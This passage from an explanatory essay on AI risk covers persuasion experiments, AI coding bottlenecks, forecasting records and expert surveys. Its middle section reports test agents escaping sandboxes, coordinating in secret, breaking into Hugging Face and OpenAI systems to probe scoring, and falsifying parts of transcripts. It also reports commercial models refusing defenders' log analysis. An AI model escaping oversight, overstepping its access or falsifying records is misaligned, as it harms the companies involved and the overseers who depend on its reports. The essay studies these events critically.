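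In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence, compared with about 21 pence for the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that donation tests cost people very little is even stronger when the sum is £1.

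When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither kind of conversation detectably affected how much they gave.

Getting people to change an opinion or donate a bonus is much less than controlling them. The participants had agreed to talk, could leave after two exchanges and had almost nothing to lose. To take control of a company or a government by persuasion, a system would have to get particular people to act against their own interests, and to keep doing so when colleagues objected. The AI in these experiments also argued for positions that people had given it, so any influence was held by the people running it. Hackenburg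 and colleagues expect persuasive AI to strengthen whoever deploys or supplies it.

AI could still have a large total effect by holding many conversations at once. At the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour, a million 14-minute conversations would cost about £33 million in pay. But a campaign would also have to find a million people willing to chat for that long, and being better at arguing doesn't guarantee that it could.

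### From code to software that people use

A similar limit appears in software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 180% more sets of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

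Before releasing a program, people have to check the code, combine it with other work and decide whether it is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, so more of one can hardly make up for a shortage of the other. With equal weights for the two, even unlimited AI output would raise a stage's output by only 26%.

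Getting people to use the software is harder still. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or are competing for the same limited attention. If attention is the limit, a more intelligent programmer could win users from other apps but couldn't give people more time to use apps.

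In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and found that code review became a bottleneck. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal to double the number of approved code changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 changes a month, up from 21, and the company attributed about 90% of all changes to AI. After removing trends that affected everyone, the researchers estimated more cautiously that developers' own use of AI raised their output by 46%.

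The number of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company mostly used AI reviewers to handle the extra work. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while AI systems reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People also commented less on the changes they reviewed. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but that measure misses many faults, including code that will be hard to maintain.

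These bottlenecks could shrink if AI gets better at reviewing and releasing software, or at helping people find programs they want. The app data cover barely a year of widespread use of coding agents, and new products may need longer to find users. A company can also remove a bottleneck by no longer requiring a person to do the work, as this one partly did. An AI system then has more influence over what the company produces, even if it hasn't become more capable. Managers could reverse the decision, but they would need many more reviewers or have to accept fewer changes.

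Developers and their employers own the software and any income from it, so more output wouldn't give AI control. In both studies, AI also worked within procedures that people had set, but in July 2026, AI systems got around such procedures.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products, could exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents escaped from test environments that were supposed to have no internet access, and reached parts of OpenAI's own research systems, an application on the cloud service Modal, and Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruders obtained some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

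OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the safety group Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Together they did things that none could have done alone, which is consistent with Karnofsky's argument about large numbers of copies. Contrary to his assumption that the copies would all cooperate, some agents got in each other's way and others refused to take part, but these refusals did not prevent the attack.

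The agents were trying to pass their test, and many had impossible tasks. Most already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly assumed the scoring would reject it. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The intrusion didn't improve their scores. So agents can be capable enough to break into a company and still badly misjudge their own situation.

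Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials, then announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. They also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the material looked like an attack, so they used a freely available model on their own computers.

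OpenAI noticed on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. It stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day. The agents in METR's data had already become much less active because many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. One team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious this was. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system by 8 July, and agents were back on the internet the same day.

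### Two readings of the incident

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one people will get. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, took a calmer view. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do, somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026).

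Carreira's description is compatible with the alarming reading, since the July agents, like Russell's coffee robot, could do harm without any hostility. The incident is also evidence against the assumption in Luuk's model that nobody can get around an approval. OpenAI had restricted the agents' access, but they used their skill at finding flaws to gain access that nobody had granted.

The incident can be read as reassuring because people still controlled the computers on which the agents ran. OpenAI could stop the tests, isolate the model mainly responsible and delay other training. It later found that the instructions and software around its public products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but it had improved that monitoring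 using what it learned from the incident. These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safeguards matter if companies use them, but OpenAI hadn't applied several of its own in July.

Both readings depend heavily on OpenAI's account. METR's team spent six days at the company and saw over a thousand full transcripts. But OpenAI set the dates the team could investigate and could remove non-public information from the team's report. The team also had to read most of the material with AI tools that were often unreliable, and its inquiry didn't cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

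### What stronger systems might do differently

People stopped this intrusion, but that is weak evidence that they could stop one by a much more capable system. Even if they had stopped ten out of ten, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, which would still produce a perfect record about one time in twenty. That calculation holds only if future systems resemble past ones and people know about every attempt. But a list of incidents includes only those somebody noticed, so the intrusions that would matter most could be missing from it.

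A stronger system might also remove the advantages people had in July. Stopping the tests wouldn't stop a system that had moved to machines outside its developer's control. Investigators reconstructed the attack from records of the agents' actions. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and if a future system could falsify its records convincingly, people might not know what had happened or whether the attack was over.

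These results don't show that a more capable system would succeed. Defenders could use equally capable AI to find flaws first, and getting into servers doesn't give a system command of an army or a power grid. The persuasion experiments tested an advantage in speed and volume, so they don't show whether a system with much better ideas could persuade people to do things they now refuse to do.

The coding studies are also a poor guide to what a system could do if it ignored people's rules. Such a system wouldn't have to wait for human review, but it would still depend on people if its plans required them to use what it made.

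## Forecasts and expert surveys

Nobody can yet test a system much more capable than today's, so anyone asking when such systems will arrive has to rely on forecasts. The accuracy of past forecasts is also relevant to Vinge's claim that superhuman intelligence would make the future unpredictable. If AI is already having that effect, forecasts should be becoming less accurate.

### Dates for a singularity

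*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date, one of the most precise anyone has given for a singularity, has just passed. On their curve, a hyperbola, the population doubles each time the period left before the singularity halves. Starting from 3 billion people in 1960, with about 67 years to go, it gives 6 billion in 1993 and 12 billion in 2010. The real figures were about 5.6 billion and 7 billion. The forecast was fairly good for thirty years and then failed badly, because people were having fewer children. As Ord warned, a curve can fit the available data and still be wrong about where growth leads.

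Good's date of 2000 also passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Thirty years after Vinge's 1993 forecast, machines were superhuman only at games and other narrow tasks, but his outer limit of 2030 is still about four years away. Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045, and neither date has arrived. He had data showing that the price of computing was falling, and it has continued to fall, but he had to guess how much computing a given level of intelligence would require.

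### AI 2027 and its grades

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it gives figures for each stage. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that he and his co-authors had accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for detail. When they started writing, the scenario's timing was close to the median (the date thought as likely to be too early as too late) of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

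In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 predictions for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
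| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that transition would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

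The 65% figure depends on how one combines the results. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median gives 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. The grade for METR's time horizons could be 104% or 66%, because the graph the authors originally published contained an error. They were also grading their own work. Even an independent grader could have tested only the early part of the scenario, which describes impressive but unreliable AI agents, because its startling claims concern 2027.

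The authors' expected dates moved later during 2025. By the time they graded the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier. In November they published another update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Changing a forecast in response to new evidence is reasonable, but a date that moves by years and back again within about eighteen months is a poor basis for planning.

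### Trends and particular events

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

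| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI progressed faster than both groups expected, but they overestimated progress in climate technology. Their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. AI can't have caused that error, and people often misjudge new technologies, so large errors in forecasts about AI aren't evidence that intelligent machines have made the world harder to predict.

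Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

The institute's later panel has also been too cautious about AI. In November and December 2025, its members forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader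 pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. That score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, so this single result is weaker evidence than it looks.

A second case from the same panel strengthens the conclusion. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, experts predicted that the longest METR time horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030. Getting there from 3.1 hours would take about 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months even at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months.

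Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. Participants in a survey about AI in 2025 expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They underestimated the leading companies' revenue, predicting only about half the actual figure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* acknowledges that they overshot on benchmarks but advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response. It adds that someone who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong things can expect rapid gains on them and still think human-level AI is far away.

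Forecasts of particular events have a mixed record. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast through 2026. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, calls the 2021 forecast almost entirely right in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo foresaw that the United States would restrict chip exports to China and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy, but he expected these in 2024 and 2025, and both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't materialize.

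Bolder forecasts did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 "mostly false". Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. No OpenAI model did, although well-calibrated 60% forecasts fail 40% of the time.

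Trends have been the easiest to forecast, despite some large errors. Forecasters have often foreseen particular events but put them in the wrong year, and their dates for superhuman AI have been the least accurate. Even a good forecast of a test score is little help in predicting what people or machines will do with the ability it measures, and Vinge thought nobody could foresee that.

### What researchers think of an intelligence explosion

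*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of AI systems recursively improving themselves, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven researchers mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

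Many expected a similar sequence, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more of the research. Fifteen drew a distinction between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought producing ideas would be easy but telling which ones were good would be hard.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had watched systems improve quickly and earlier objections fail. Some academics said their colleagues value scepticism, and one said that anyone who mentions an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Each group also has reasons to be biased. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which raise money by promising it,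 while academics who talk about it may lose funding.

These counts describe only the people interviewed. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven took part. They found ten participants through recommendations and personal contacts, and seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. They used Claude to classify some of the answers. They report in the abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to keep the most capable research systems for internal use, but in the results that only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer did.

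In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers to judge an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 9% thought the argument "quite likely" to be broadly correct (a probability above 80%), 20% thought it "likely" (61–80%), and 71% gave it 60% or less (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). Because the argument specifies a more than tenfold increase, someone who expected AI to make research only five times faster could still answer "unlikely".

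In an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 26.2% said recursive self-improvement already existed (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 2026), and another 21.4% expected it within two years. Even if the sample were random, the 26.2% figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points. The survey's definition required only that a system help create a better version, which could then continue the process with little human intervention. People who answered yes may have been thinking of the help that AI already gives, which is much less than an intelligence explosion. The survey also found that 69.6% thought superintelligence would require a fundamental breakthrough (Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*).

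### When researchers expect machines to outperform people

AI Impacts also asks researchers when they expect high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the 2016 survey (45 years away), 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In the latest responses, from December 2024, it was 2042 (18 years away), according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

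AI Impacts sent that survey to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. Staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a bias in the other direction, since people optimistic about AI may be more likely to work in the field. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the respondents hadn't seen any of the systems released in 2025 or 2026.

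The wording of the question matters even more. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the median answer was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 median for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so such machines could presumably do every occupation too, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts isn't sure why the answers differ. At least some of them must be impressions that people never checked against one another, so 2042 is too rough to rely on as a prediction, though it gives some sign of what researchers expect and how their expectations have changed.

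The same problem affects estimates of danger. In the 2024 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. But when more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their main concern in another study, only 3% named existential risk. A person can believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still name a different main concern, because the catastrophe may feel more remote than problems that are already happening.

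*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence under a demanding definition. A commercial system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expected year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

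Reports often shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but that date assumes AGI arrives this century, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rising past 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because the median probability and the median date may come from different people. The panel's earlier underestimates are a reason to expect an earlier date, but forecasters can underestimate progress on a programming test and still be right that AI will take decades to master every profession.

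An earlier question to the same panel caused a more serious misunderstanding. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 40% likely and expects all the panelists to agree on what happened. The most likely percentage choosing "rapid" is then zero, although the average over both outcomes is 40%. The institute corrected the wording of its report but said the main findings still held.

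### Disagreement and the prediction horizon

Experts on the panel disagree widely. In 2025 a quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. This shows that the experts don't share a reliable method for answering the question, though one could still exist. Agreement wouldn't prove that the future was predictable either. For example, most superforecasters wrongly thought that AI was very unlikely to win a gold medal in mathematics by 2025.

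Showing that a prediction horizon exists requires checking a huge number of past forecasts, which is how meteorologists can locate theirs. Nobody has done this for AI. The tournament's comparison with simple rules comes closest, but it covers only about three years and a handful of questions about AI.

We also can't yet use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the tournament, people who did well on the questions with known outcomes were about as worried about human extinction as those who did badly. The next group of questions will be resolved in 2030, the last year of Vinge's range. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.
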